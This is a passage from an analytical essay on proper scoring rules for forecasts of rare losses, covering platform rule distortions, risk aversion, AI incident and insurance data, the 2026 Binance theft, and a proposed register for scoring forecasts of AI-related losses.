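Platforms limit the probabilities forecasters can report to prevent infinite log scores. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a range of 0.1% to 99.9% for yes-or-no questions. Forecasts therefore can't distinguish between risks below 0.1%, such as the firm's chance of a loss above $100 million.

| | Lighter (γ = 1/3) | True (γ = 2/3) | Heavier (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
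| No floor | 0.002% | 0.063% | 0.11% |
| Floor of 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| Floor of 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With a floor of 1%, all three forecasters get the same score whatever happens. An insurer who took their reports literally would expect 10 such losses a year among 1,000 firms, when the true average is 0.6.

Rounding has a similar effect. Some platforms accept only whole percentages, so a forecaster who believes 0.1% has to choose between zero and 1%. Under the Brier score, zero is by far the better choice.

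For questions about amounts, Metaculus adds an extra 1% of probability to every forecast, spread evenly over the question's range. If a question about the firm's loss ran from zero to $1 billion on a linear scale, this would add 0.9 percentage points to the forecast chance of a loss above $100 million, which is about 14 times the true chance. After a $500 million loss, the true forecast would outscore the lighter-tailed one by only about 0.02, down from 5.17.

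Limits on extreme probabilities can still improve scores when forecasters are overconfident. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, in an autumn 2025 survey of AI forecasting systems, capping extreme probabilities was the practice most strongly associated with better results among the winners. Under the log score, raising a 0.1% forecast to 1% improves the average score if such events happen more than about 0.4% of the time, but worsens it if they are as rare as forecast.

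### Risk aversion

A forecaster paid by the log score loses a lot of money when a rare event happens. Reporting a higher probability works like insurance, since it costs a little in every quiet period and reduces the largest loss. To see how much a risk-averse forecaster might buy, suppose each outcome hurts in proportion to e^(a × score), where a measures risk aversion. Someone who believes p and reports r then minimizes

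p × r^(−a) + (1 − p) × (1 − r)^(−a),

and the best report satisfies

r/(1 − r) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(1 + a)).

When a is 0, this is the honest report. The next table gives the best report for someone who believes 0.1%, assuming a point of either score is worth the same amount of money.

| Risk aversion | Would give up this much to avoid a coin toss for one point | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
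| None (a = 0) | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mild (a = 0.1) | 0.05 points | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| Strong (a = 1) | 0.43 points | 3.1% | 0.27% |

The log score produces much more exaggeration because it puts more money at risk. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) cites experiments by Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich in which people distorted their probability reports to hedge or to avoid risk.

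### Platform rules that are not proper

Good Judgment Open is a public site from which the company Good Judgment recruits superforecasters. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that the site's scoring rule was not proper, although it used the Brier score. The site averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question was open. Many questions closed as soon as the event happened, so early forecasts counted for more if the event happened soon.

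In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports p for two weeks and zero afterwards expects a score of

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

Someone who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74%. Sempere and Lawsen also describe a two-year question with a 1% risk confined to the first day, and give the best report as 99.86%. That figure seems to be a mistake, because their own formula gives about 88%, but even 88% is far above the 1% the forecaster believes.

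The effect is smaller when the event could happen at any time. If the firm's 2% risk of a large loss were spread evenly over a one-year question, the best opening report would be about 12%. Halfway through the year, when the true remaining risk is 1.0%, the best report would be 1.4%.

A platform can fix this by continuing to count the days after a question closes early and giving them a score that doesn't depend on the forecast. Metaculus scores those days as zero. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw during the original US government tournament, but the other participants had voted against fixing it. The company's private platform for superforecasters uses a proper rule.

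The public site's scoring doesn't appear to have changed. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, whose scoring section dates from August 2023, still describes how the site averages daily scores, multiplies the result by the share of possible days with an active forecast, and closes most "before" questions once the event happens. CSET-Foretell, another platform that Sempere and Lawsen criticised, later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed.

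Even a proper rule can fail if forecasters value early rewards more than late ones. Suppose a volcano has a 2% chance of erupting in the next few months and no chance afterwards, but the question stays open for 20 years if there is no eruption. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a year values the reward for a correct "no" at 38% of the same reward received now. Under the Brier score, that person's best report is 5.1%. Hoga and Lehmann prove that discounting distorts reports in this way and find strong evidence of it in data from a Metaculus tournament. Grading forecasts only after disasters has a similar effect, because in both cases the outcome determines how much the score counts.

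### Forecasters who doubt their own numbers

Buchweitz and colleagues also ask what forecasters should do if they suspect that their distribution is wrong. Proper scores often penalize overestimates and underestimates unequally, so these forecasters may have reason to shift their forecasts in the direction that is penalized less.

For rare events, the log score penalizes a tenfold overstatement of the probability about five times as much as a tenfold understatement. This difference doesn't by itself justify leaning low when in doubt, because the calculation holds the true probability fixed and varies the forecast. A forecaster in doubt has to choose one forecast when the true probability could be any of several values.

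Suppose a forecaster's best guess is 0.1%, but the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The average is 0.505%, which is the best report under both the Brier score and the log score. Even reporting 1% gives a better expected log score than reporting 0.1% (0.033 compared with 0.036, where lower is better). The 1% possibility matters more because it accounts for nearly all the expected events.

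The same reasoning applies to the tail index. If the firm's γ is equally likely to be half or double the best guess of 2/3, the single Pareto distribution with the best expected log score has an index of 0.83. The best adjustment can differ for other scores and distributions. For exponentially distributed losses whose scale may shift up or down by the same factor, Buchweitz and colleagues show that widening the forecast improves the expected CRPS, while narrowing it improves the expected quadratic score, a version of the Brier score for densities.

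Whether this is dishonest is debatable. A forecaster who thinks the event's probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% believes the event has a 0.505% chance, so reporting 0.505% is honest. For whole distributions, the best report is the mixture of all the possible distributions, as Buchweitz and colleagues acknowledge. A conflict arises only when a forecaster can't specify the mixture or has to submit a single standard curve. Their argument is therefore mainly a warning against reporting a best guess as if it were certain.

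The choice of score also affects forecasters that have no prize to win. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports training a language model on yes-or-no questions with each of five strictly proper rules as the reward, keeping everything else the same. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, while training on the log score gave the best log score and the best calibration.

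### The same pressures on point forecasts

Prizes distort point forecasts too. If the contest uses squared error, a forecast of zero for the firm beats the true mean of $0.6 million whenever the average loss is below $0.3 million. That happens in 98% of single years and about half the time over 34 firm-years. Under absolute error, zero is the best report even without a prize. Under squared error, risk aversion instead favors a higher forecast, because it reduces the largest errors, which come in years with large losses.

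Contestants may also shift their forecasts away from the centre just to differ from their rivals. Witkowski and colleagues imagine three forecasters who all know that an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three report 0.5, each wins a third of the time, but if one reports slightly less while the others stay at 0.5, that forecaster wins nearly half the time.

### Remedies and their limits

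Organisers can pay everyone according to their total score instead of rewarding only the winner. This restores the incentive for risk-neutral forecasters to be honest, but the incentive is tiny under the Brier score. At $1,000 a point, reporting zero on all 100 of the 1-in-1,000 questions costs an average of 10 cents more than honest reporting. Under the log score, reporting 1 in 10,000 on all of them costs an average of $140 more, but a single event then triggers a deduction of $9,210. Forecasters might need to put down deposits, and risk-averse ones would report probabilities that differ from their beliefs.

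Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, and pays nothing for a negative total. It calls this effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters, given enough independent questions, but concedes that forecasters with totals near zero might gain slightly by exaggerating. Some contests also set a minimum score for prizes. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament*, for a 2026 contest, require a sufficiently high peer score for any prize, which may tempt forecasters just below the cutoff to take risks.

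Forecasters are less likely to win by denying rare risks when they are scored on more questions. Over 10,000 questions about 1-in-1,000 events, always reporting zero outscores honest forecasting only about 3% of the time under the Brier score and almost never under the log score. But few organisers can ask that many questions, and Monroe and colleagues' expert still has reason to hedge.

Lotteries can make honesty the best strategy even with a single prize. In Witkowski and colleagues' design for n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

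1/n + (1/n) × (the others' average Brier score − own Brier score).

A better expected score always gives a forecaster a better chance of winning the prize. Risk aversion no longer matters, because there are only two possible results and everyone prefers winning. For several independent questions, organisers can hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries.

For rare events, however, the results of these lotteries are almost pure chance. On one of the 1-in-1,000 questions, the honest forecaster has a 50.00005% chance of beating the one who says zero. The honest forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard deviation only after about 4 trillion lotteries, compared with about 16,000 questions if organisers added up the Brier scores instead. The log score separates such forecasts better, but it is unbounded, and Witkowski and colleagues prove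 that, under mild conditions, no lottery of this kind can rank forecasters correctly by an unbounded score.

Sempere and Lawsen point out that a lottery gives forecasters little reason to work hard if a better score barely improves their odds of winning, but gives them reason to misreport their beliefs again if it improves those odds too much. Winners may also care more about the publicity than the money, so Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping them anonymous. A developer of the software behind Good Judgment Open, posting as BenRoesch, reported that lotteries had seemed "somewhat helpful" and advised against top-heavy rewards.

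## What could a forecast of AI-incident losses be checked against?

To score a forecast, an examiner has to know what happened. An insurer can check its forecasts of claims against the dates and amounts of its payments. For AI incidents, there are many counts but few records of what the incidents cost, and the largest losses people worry about have never occurred.

### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone may submit a report, and the editors also search for incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, which brought the incident numbers up to 1618. Atherton had listed 108 for the three months to the end of January.

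That increase is weak evidence of how often AI causes harm. About 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, because manipulated videos around an election there led Atherton to search back through the local press. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of frequency. Entries can also arrive years late, and this batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the counts for past years keep changing, so a question about the number of incidents in 2026 has to specify the date on which the count will be checked.

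The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a broader monitor that draws on news articles. It listed about 18,000 incidents and hazards in autumn 2026, 11 times as many as the AI Incident Database had by July. Some other well-known figures come from the AI Incident Database, so they are not independent of it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to sort the database's entries by type of risk and severity, and Stanford University's AI Index takes its yearly totals from the same database.

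A forecast of any of these counts can be scored if the question specifies the database and the date. But the score would partly reward forecasters for predicting press coverage and the editors' research plans.

### Incidents per use

Incident counts also need to be compared with how much people use AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: AI Incident Database entries about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), lawsuits, and two sets of enforcement figures, such as banned accounts, from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending.

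The incident index rose from 1 in 2023 to 3.8 in 2025, while the usage index rose from 1 to 19.3, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Leaving out any one series gives a fall of between 69% and 89%.

The evidence for a real improvement is weaker than it appears from those figures. A banned account may mean that a harm was prevented, and a company that looks harder finds more accounts to ban. Trout and colleagues also suspect that the press increasingly ignores routine AI failures, which would make the fall look larger than it was. They found that the ratio of OpenAI's enforcement figures to the number of messages its own users sent fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. The study is frank about these weaknesses, but the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), produced the index and sells AI insurance.

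For a forecast of total losses, the near-quadrupling of the incident index matters more than the fall in the ratio, but neither figure measures how much the incidents cost.

### What incidents cost

Trout and colleagues point out that public databases rarely if ever give exact costs. Of the 122 titles in Atherton's list from Incident 1471 to Incident 1592, only seven mention a sum of money. Five of these concern scams and one concerns a trading bot that a user tricked, with sums from about $2,000 to nearly $1 million. The seventh mentions $75 million in proceeds linked to scam networks that reportedly used an AI-powered platform, with no indication of how much of the money depended on AI.

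Larger sums come mostly from courts. The examples in the table come from *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, except for a verdict against Tesla, which comes from Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026).

| Case | Sum | What the sum is |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy | 812 Canadian dollars | Loss to the airline |
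| Fraudsters used a deepfake of executives at the engineering firm Arup | $25 million | Loss to the firm |
| Google's AI search summaries allegedly defamed a company | $110 million | Amount claimed |
| A Tesla crashed fatally while using Autopilot | Over $240 million | Jury's award |
| Anthropic faced a copyright suit over its training data | $1.5 billion | Settlement |

CSIS attributes all of these except the Tesla case to AI systems confidently generating false content, but that describes only the chatbot and the search summaries. The Arup fraudsters used AI as they intended, and the Anthropic case concerned how the company obtained its training data. Fitting a single distribution to the five sums would mix payments with demands, and errors with fraud.

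Court records are also incomplete and slow, because parties settle many cases privately and others take years. The number of cases depends heavily on how an AI lawsuit is defined. CSIS cites an estimate of about 800 consumer lawsuits related to AI against US businesses in 2025 alone, while the litigation database that Trout and colleagues used had 173 suits over generative AI and similar systems for 2023 to 2025.

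Trout and colleagues argue that the worst incidents are getting more expensive. They contrast the Air Canada refund with recent wrongful-death suits, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They may be right, but the largest loss in a growing collection tends to rise even if the underlying distribution stays the same. With a tail index of 2/3, as in the running example, the typical largest loss grows in proportion to the number of losses raised to the power 2/3. If the number of losses had grown as fast as the incident index, the largest would have grown about 2.4-fold without any change in the risk per incident. A few prominent cases aren't enough to distinguish that effect from a real increase in severity.

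### Insurers' claims

Insurers' private claims could fill some of the gaps, because each paid claim links an event to an amount. But insurers often don't know which claims involved AI. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, in March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) was "silent". Silent exposure comes from cyber, professional liability and other policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers may therefore record a claim over a chatbot's bad advice as ordinary professional negligence.

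Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) state in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that closed claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist. They instead used 10,037 incidents from VCDB (a public database of cyber incidents), real logs of coding agents, and a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks. In the simulation, pricing each task from the agent's actions and the customer's circumstances cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569.

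The researchers generated the losses from their own rules, so the small error mainly shows that detailed pricing can recover those rules. The same result with real claims would be remarkable. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 labels they reviewed, which makes the rules plausible, but no insurer had paid the losses. The cyber incidents are also an imperfect stand-in, because cyber insurance mainly concerns breaches and outages, and an agent can delete a customer's data without anyone breaking in.

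### Exclusions and the first AI policies

Many insurers are trying to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, effective January 1, 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, though, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own.

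A few insurers do offer explicit cover for AI risks. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Munich Re began covering declining model performance in 2018, and the specialists Armilla and AIUC launched liability cover in 2025. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on such policies at $50 million. OpenAI has reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks.

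It is hard to say how much of the risk these products cover. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 policies, endorsements and exclusions, but they coded insurers' public statements, which may differ from the contracts and from what insurers eventually pay. CSIS reproduces a table that compares 14 AI risks with eight lines of insurance, and 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. That figure overstates how much is uninsured, since a firm needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss.

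The shift will also change what the claims data contain. If an insurer excludes AI, its records will show no payment for an AI loss, however large the loss was. Under a policy with a $50 million limit, a $1 billion loss will appear as a $50 million payment. But explicit policies will label claims as AI losses, and Trout and colleagues think this may be the more important function of the early policies.

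### One provider, many losses

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models behind over 80% of deployments. Elsewhere in the study, they describe the figure as a share of business spending on access to models, a narrower measure because it excludes models that companies run on their own computers. They cite a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures for both versions. Under either one, a fault in one provider's model could affect thousands of businesses at once.

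Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The average total is $10 million a year in both of these cases:

- If the losses are independent, about ten firms have one each year, and the total has a standard deviation of $3 million.
- If all the losses come from one shared fault, the total is zero in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The standard deviation is $99 million.

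Xu and colleagues prove that adding firms doesn't diversify away the risk from a shared fault. If one such fault produced 1,000 database entries, they would count as a single observation of how often providers fail, as with a cyber catastrophe.

Two practices reduce the danger of a shared failure. According to Trout and colleagues, most developers of AI applications keep a second provider ready, and each provider offers several families of models with different weaknesses. The nearest precedent for such a failure is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which cost the United States an estimated tens of billions of dollars, though the fault was in conventional security software.

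### The Binance theft

Even when a loss is enormous and public, people can reasonably disagree about whether it was an AI loss. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company published a preliminary account on November 3, which The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises. The theft took several steps:

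1. In June, an engineer who was trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets.
2. In September, the attackers put another employee through a fake job interview. As *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer* (2026) describes, it included a video meeting with the head of a fictitious company. The employee then downloaded a coding exercise that contained malware.
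3. On October 20, the attackers used that employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet engineers' devices. One of these had permission to deploy software on Binance's systems.
4. On October 29, they used stolen credentials to run a script that reached the service for approving transactions.

The AI tool gave the attackers control of the computers they needed for the last step, but they also needed the fake interview, the malware, the stolen credentials and an engineer with the right permission.

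The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for the Binance theft, and North Korea denied it. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*, report that North Korean hackers had already stolen $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. They quote Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, as saying that North Korea had people capable of the Binance theft before AI, and that AI tools now allow many more attackers to attempt such thefts.

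The size of the loss is open to interpretation too. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* gives the amount stolen as $6.34 billion, of which Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. If Binance recovers all the frozen and intercepted funds, the loss will be about $3.49 billion. Binance has promised to cover the loss, so its customers may eventually lose nothing from the theft itself.

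### One forecast, two grades

Suppose that at the start of 2026 two forecasters gave the probability of "AI losses above $1 billion in 2026", meaning at least one incident of that size. One said 2% and the other 30%. An examiner could reasonably define an AI loss in either of two ways:

- Contribution: the use or failure of an AI system was part of how the loss came about.
- Necessity: the loss would not have happened without AI.

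The Binance loss meets the first definition whether it is $6.34 billion or $3.49 billion, but on Saxe's view it probably fails the second. If no other incident qualifies by the end of the year, the scores will be as follows (lower is better).

| Definition and score | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution (yes): log score | 3.91 | 1.20 |
| Contribution (yes): Brier score | 0.96 | 0.49 |
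| Necessity (no): log score | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Necessity (no): Brier score | 0.0004 | 0.09 |

Under both scores, the winner depends on which definition the examiner uses. Forecasters who don't know which definition applies have to predict the examiner's choice as well as the losses.

Contribution is easier to check, because an investigation can establish whether the attackers used the tool. But as AI becomes part of ordinary work, this criterion will cover more and more losses, including many in which AI hardly mattered. Necessity is closer to what most people mean by a loss caused by AI, but it depends on what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. North Korean hackers may have been capable of such a theft without AI, but that doesn't show that these attackers would have reached those two engineers' computers some other way.

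Even after the definition is fixed, anyone scoring a distributional forecast must still settle the amount of the loss. Suppose two forecasters agree on the chance of an AI loss above $1 billion but use tail indices of 1/3 and 2/3 for its size. If the scorer records the loss as $6.34 billion, the log score of the forecaster with the lighter tail (index 1/3) is 2.08 worse than the other's. If the scorer records $3.49 billion, the gap is 1.18.

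The question also has to define which losses count. If "AI losses" meant the total for the year, the examiner would have to add up all the scams and errors whose costs nobody has published. It would also be unclear whether a question about 2025 covered Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The company agreed to it that year, but the copying took place earlier, and assembling training data is arguably neither the use nor the failure of an AI system.

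### Losses that have not happened

Trout and colleagues reserve "societal-scale" for catastrophes that cost more than $50 billion, such as an AI-enabled biological attack or the collapse of critical infrastructure. No AI incident on record has cost nearly that much. Even if we count the whole Binance theft as an AI loss, it comes to about an eighth of that amount.

A yes-or-no forecast of a catastrophe can be scored on a year without one, but a few such years are weak evidence that the chance is low. If the chance were 20% a year, three years in a row without a catastrophe would still happen about half the time.

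Risk modellers can estimate what a catastrophe would cost. Trout and colleagues suggest that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce US economic output by several trillion dollars over five years if it caused a slowdown. Insurers need such scenarios for planning. But these figures are also forecasts, so comparing another forecast with them would measure agreement between modellers.

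Forecasts of rare disasters can eventually be checked, as they were for nuclear power. Trout and colleagues report that early insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a contemporary government study estimated one in 20,000. A later review found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. With 100 reactors running, the first estimate implies an accident every four years and the second one every 200 years, so a few decades of operation were enough to tell them apart. Reactors are easy to count and change slowly. The usage index is a first attempt at a unit like the reactor-year for AI, but it mixes consumers' messages with business spending, and the systems behind it change within months.

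## Can actuarial scoring be used for the tail risks of AI?

The mathematics of proper scores is the same whether a loss comes from a burst pipe or an AI agent. But insurers also need enough losses that are mostly independent, a fairly stable risk, agreement about what happened, and someone left to score the forecasts. AI losses make all of these conditions harder to meet, and each failure affects a score differently.

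### Enough losses from a stable risk

Scores can't reliably separate good forecasts from bad ones when there are few losses to score. In the running example, it takes about 43 losses above $10 million to show that the lighter forecast is wrong, and about 450 to show that the heavier one is. Public records of AI incidents rarely give the amount lost, so for now a ranking of forecasters by how well they predicted loss sizes would mostly reflect luck.

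A changing risk causes a different problem. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase each year. Suppose the annual number of serious incidents has doubled every year and is now 20. One forecaster expects 20 again next year, while another extends the trend and expects 40. If the count follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for independent events) with a true mean of λ, forecasting half the mean worsens the expected log score by 0.19λ and forecasting double worsens it by 0.31λ. The first forecaster's score is therefore 7.7 worse than the second's on average if the growth continues, and the second's is 6.1 worse than the first's if it stops.

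Those margins are large enough that a single year shows who was right about that year. Propriety doesn't require a stable risk, and the score remains a fair grade for forecasts already made. But the result depends only on whether the trend continued, so it is weak evidence of who will notice the next change.

### A thousand firms, two observations

Suppose 1,000 firms use the same provider's model. Each year there is a 1% chance that the model fails in a way that causes a loss at every firm. In other years each firm has its own independent 1% chance of a loss. Each firm's total chance is then 1.99%, and the correlation ρ between any two firms' outcomes is 0.4975. The number of independent observations that would carry as much information about the average risk is

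n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.4975) = 2.0.

Adding more firms barely helps, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ. The table shows the same calculation for other mixtures, with each firm's total risk kept at about 2%.

| Share of each firm's risk that comes from the shared failure | Independent observations per year from 1,000 firms |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 1% | 93 |
| 10% | 10 |
| Half | 2 |
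| All | 1 |

An examiner who treats the firms as independent can become confident in the wrong forecaster. Suppose Ann overlooks the shared failure and gives every firm a 1% chance, while Bob gives the correct 1.99%. In a typical year without a shared failure, ten firms have losses and Ann's total log score is better by 3.1. After three such years, her lead is 2.4 times the standard deviation the examiner calculates, which most people would call significant. There is a 97% chance of no shared failure in the first three years. In a year with a shared failure, Bob's total score is better by 688.

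The examiner can avoid this by asking each forecaster for a single probability distribution over the number of firms that will have a loss, and scoring it once a year. That removes the false confidence, but it also makes clear that three years provide only three observations.

### Agreed outcomes

Leung and colleagues point out that people can describe the same AI loss as a cyber incident, a technology error, professional negligence, a media claim or a crime. As the Binance theft showed, the definition can decide which forecaster scores better. For very rare events, occasional mistakes by the judges can affect the best forecast more than the risk itself does. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance each year, and the judges wrongly declare one in 1% of the other years, the answer will be "yes" in about 1.1% of years. Under a strictly proper score, the best report is then 1.1%, about 11 times the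 real risk.

### Someone left to settle the score

For human extinction, the failure is complete. Someone who believes the chance is p and reports r will receive a score only if humanity survives, so the expected log score is

−(1 − p) ln(1 − r).

This is lowest at r = 0, however large p is. Lesser catastrophes can have a similar effect if they bankrupt the organiser or end the contest. If the chance of anyone settling the score after a catastrophe is s, the best report is

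sp/(sp + 1 − p).

A forecaster who believes p is 10% gets the best expected log score by reporting 5.3% if s is one half, and 1.1% if s is one tenth. The log score is therefore improper here, for the same reason that it is improper when an examiner weights years by their outcomes.

In principle, the organiser could restore the incentive to report honestly by paying each forecaster in advance as if the catastrophe had happened, then collecting the difference if the deadline passes without one. The expected payment would be the same as under the ordinary score. But the organiser would have to collect money decades later from forecasters who may have spent it or died, and forecasters who discount the future would still have reason to misreport.

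### A scheme that could run

The first four problems are manageable for losses of moderate size. A scheme might work as follows:

1. A register lists every loss of at least $10 million to which the use or failure of an AI system contributed. Losses from one cause count as one incident.
2. Before each year begins, forecasters state how many incidents they expect per unit of AI usage, and how this rate will change during the year.
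3. They also state what share of incidents will fall into each of five size bands. No share may be below 0.01%, so the worst possible log score for one loss is 9.2.
4. A panel settles the amounts on a date fixed in advance, using net losses after recoveries.

The first score grades timing. Multiplying the forecast rate per unit of usage by actual usage gives λ(t), the expected number of incidents per year at time t. If incidents occur at times t₁, t₂ and so on, the log score for a Poisson process is

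∫ λ(t) dt − Σ ln λ(tᵢ).

The first term penalises forecasters for expecting many incidents, and the second rewards them for forecasting a high rate when incidents occurred. *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process* (Montcho, Rue and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent proof that the log score is strictly proper for forecasts of this kind. Suppose two forecasters each expect a constant rate over the year. If 20 incidents occur, the one who expected 10 scores 3.9 worse than the one who expected 20. If the true rate rises steadily from 10 to 30 a year, a forecaster who predicts this rise scores 0.86 better on average than one who predicts a constant 20, although both expect the same total. Because this score already measures how accurate the forecast count is, organisers shouldn't add a separate score for it.

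If the organisers measure usage, they can score a forecaster's knowledge of the risk separately from guesses about growth. Suppose a forecaster expects 20 incidents at last year's usage, but usage rises by half and 30 occur. Adjusting the forecast for usage raises it to 30, which scores 2.2 better than the original 20. Insurers also need to know the total number of incidents, so the organisers should publish both the adjusted and unadjusted scores.

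The second score is the log score for the band that each loss falls into. To see what this score could achieve, suppose the register covers 1,000 firms like the one in the running example and records 20 independent losses a year. The table gives the expected number of losses in each band over five years.

| Size of loss | Lighter (γ = 1/3) | True (γ = 2/3) | Heavier (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10–20 million | 87.5 | 64.6 | 58.0 |
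| $20–50 million | 11.7 | 26.4 | 28.7 |
| $50–100 million | 0.7 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| $100 million–$1 billion | 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Above $1 billion | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If one year's 20 losses were split 13, 5, 1, 1 and 0 across these bands, the true forecast would score 18.7, the heavier one 18.8 and the lighter one 24.3. The true forecast's expected lead over the lighter one reaches twice its standard deviation after about 51 losses, or two and a half years. Its lead over the heavier one takes about 510 losses, or 25 years, to reach the same threshold. Scoring by band requires slightly more losses than scoring exact amounts, but it avoids many arguments about whether a loss was $12 million or $15 million.

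Within five years, losses in every band up to $1 billion could help to show that the lighter forecast is wrong. In the two lowest bands, it differs from the true forecast by 15 or more losses. Between $100 million and $1 billion, a single loss is strong evidence against the lighter forecast, which gives only a 10% chance of at least one, compared with 95% under the true forecast. No band could reliably distinguish the true forecast from the heavier one in that time, though the true forecast would score better about four times in five.

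The top band would probably be empty, because even under the heavier forecast the chance of a loss above $1 billion in five years is only 27%. Losses above $50 billion would occur about once in 18,000 years under the true forecast and once in 2,100 years under the heavier one, so the scheme could not show which forecast was right.

Twenty independent losses a year may also be optimistic. With five a year, it would take ten years to expose even the lighter forecast.

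### Substitutes for missing outcomes

The simplest way to get more data is to lower the threshold. If the firm's formula also held between $1 million and $10 million, the register would record about 630 losses a year instead of 20, enough to expose the heavier forecast within a year. But that is a large assumption, because we may learn little about an AI-enabled attack on a power grid from refunds for a chatbot's mistakes.

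Near misses are also more common than losses, but a forecaster has to know how often they turn into catastrophes. If there are 100 near misses a year and one in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, there will be a catastrophe about every ten years. If the proportion is one in 10,000, the interval is about 100 years. Two forecasters who disagree about that proportion could both predict the number of near misses perfectly.

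Simulated worlds can provide as many outcomes as an examiner wants. Merrill and colleagues used a strategy game partly because its randomly generated worlds could not have appeared in the models' training data. A simulation could supply the about 10,800 questions needed to distinguish a forecast of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. This would test whether a forecaster handles rare events well under the designers' rules, but the rate of disasters in a game is not evidence about the rate in the real world.

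Trout and colleagues want insurers, risk modellers and regulators to develop catastrophe scenarios for failures such as a fault at a major provider. Nobody can score a whole scenario before such a failure, but examiners can often check its parts. For example, a scenario might assume that half of a provider's customers could switch to a backup within a day, and a drill could test that assumption.

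Performance tests may be the most useful of these substitutes. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use the results as "quasi-actuarial data" to set prices, because testers can produce them before a system causes any losses. An agent can attempt thousands of tasks, so forecasts of its failure rate are easy to score, but it is difficult to estimate a customer's losses from test failures.

Xu and colleagues rated the risk of 5,000 records of coding agents at work, using features such as whether the actions were reversible. A failed run had a higher rating than a successful one 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 68% for a neural network trained on the same records. In a test on 1,000 real records, using the ratings to decide when to intervene reduced the mean of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, but those losses again came from the researchers' own rules, not from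 claims.

### Experts weighted by their record

Where outcomes are missing, experts have to fill the gap, and their record on other questions may show whom to trust. In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, experts first answer "seed" questions, to which the organiser knows or will soon know the answers. For each quantity they give a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. Over N questions, let sₖ be the share of true values that fell into each of the four ranges these quantiles create, and let pₖ be the intended share, which is 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The model calculates

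T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

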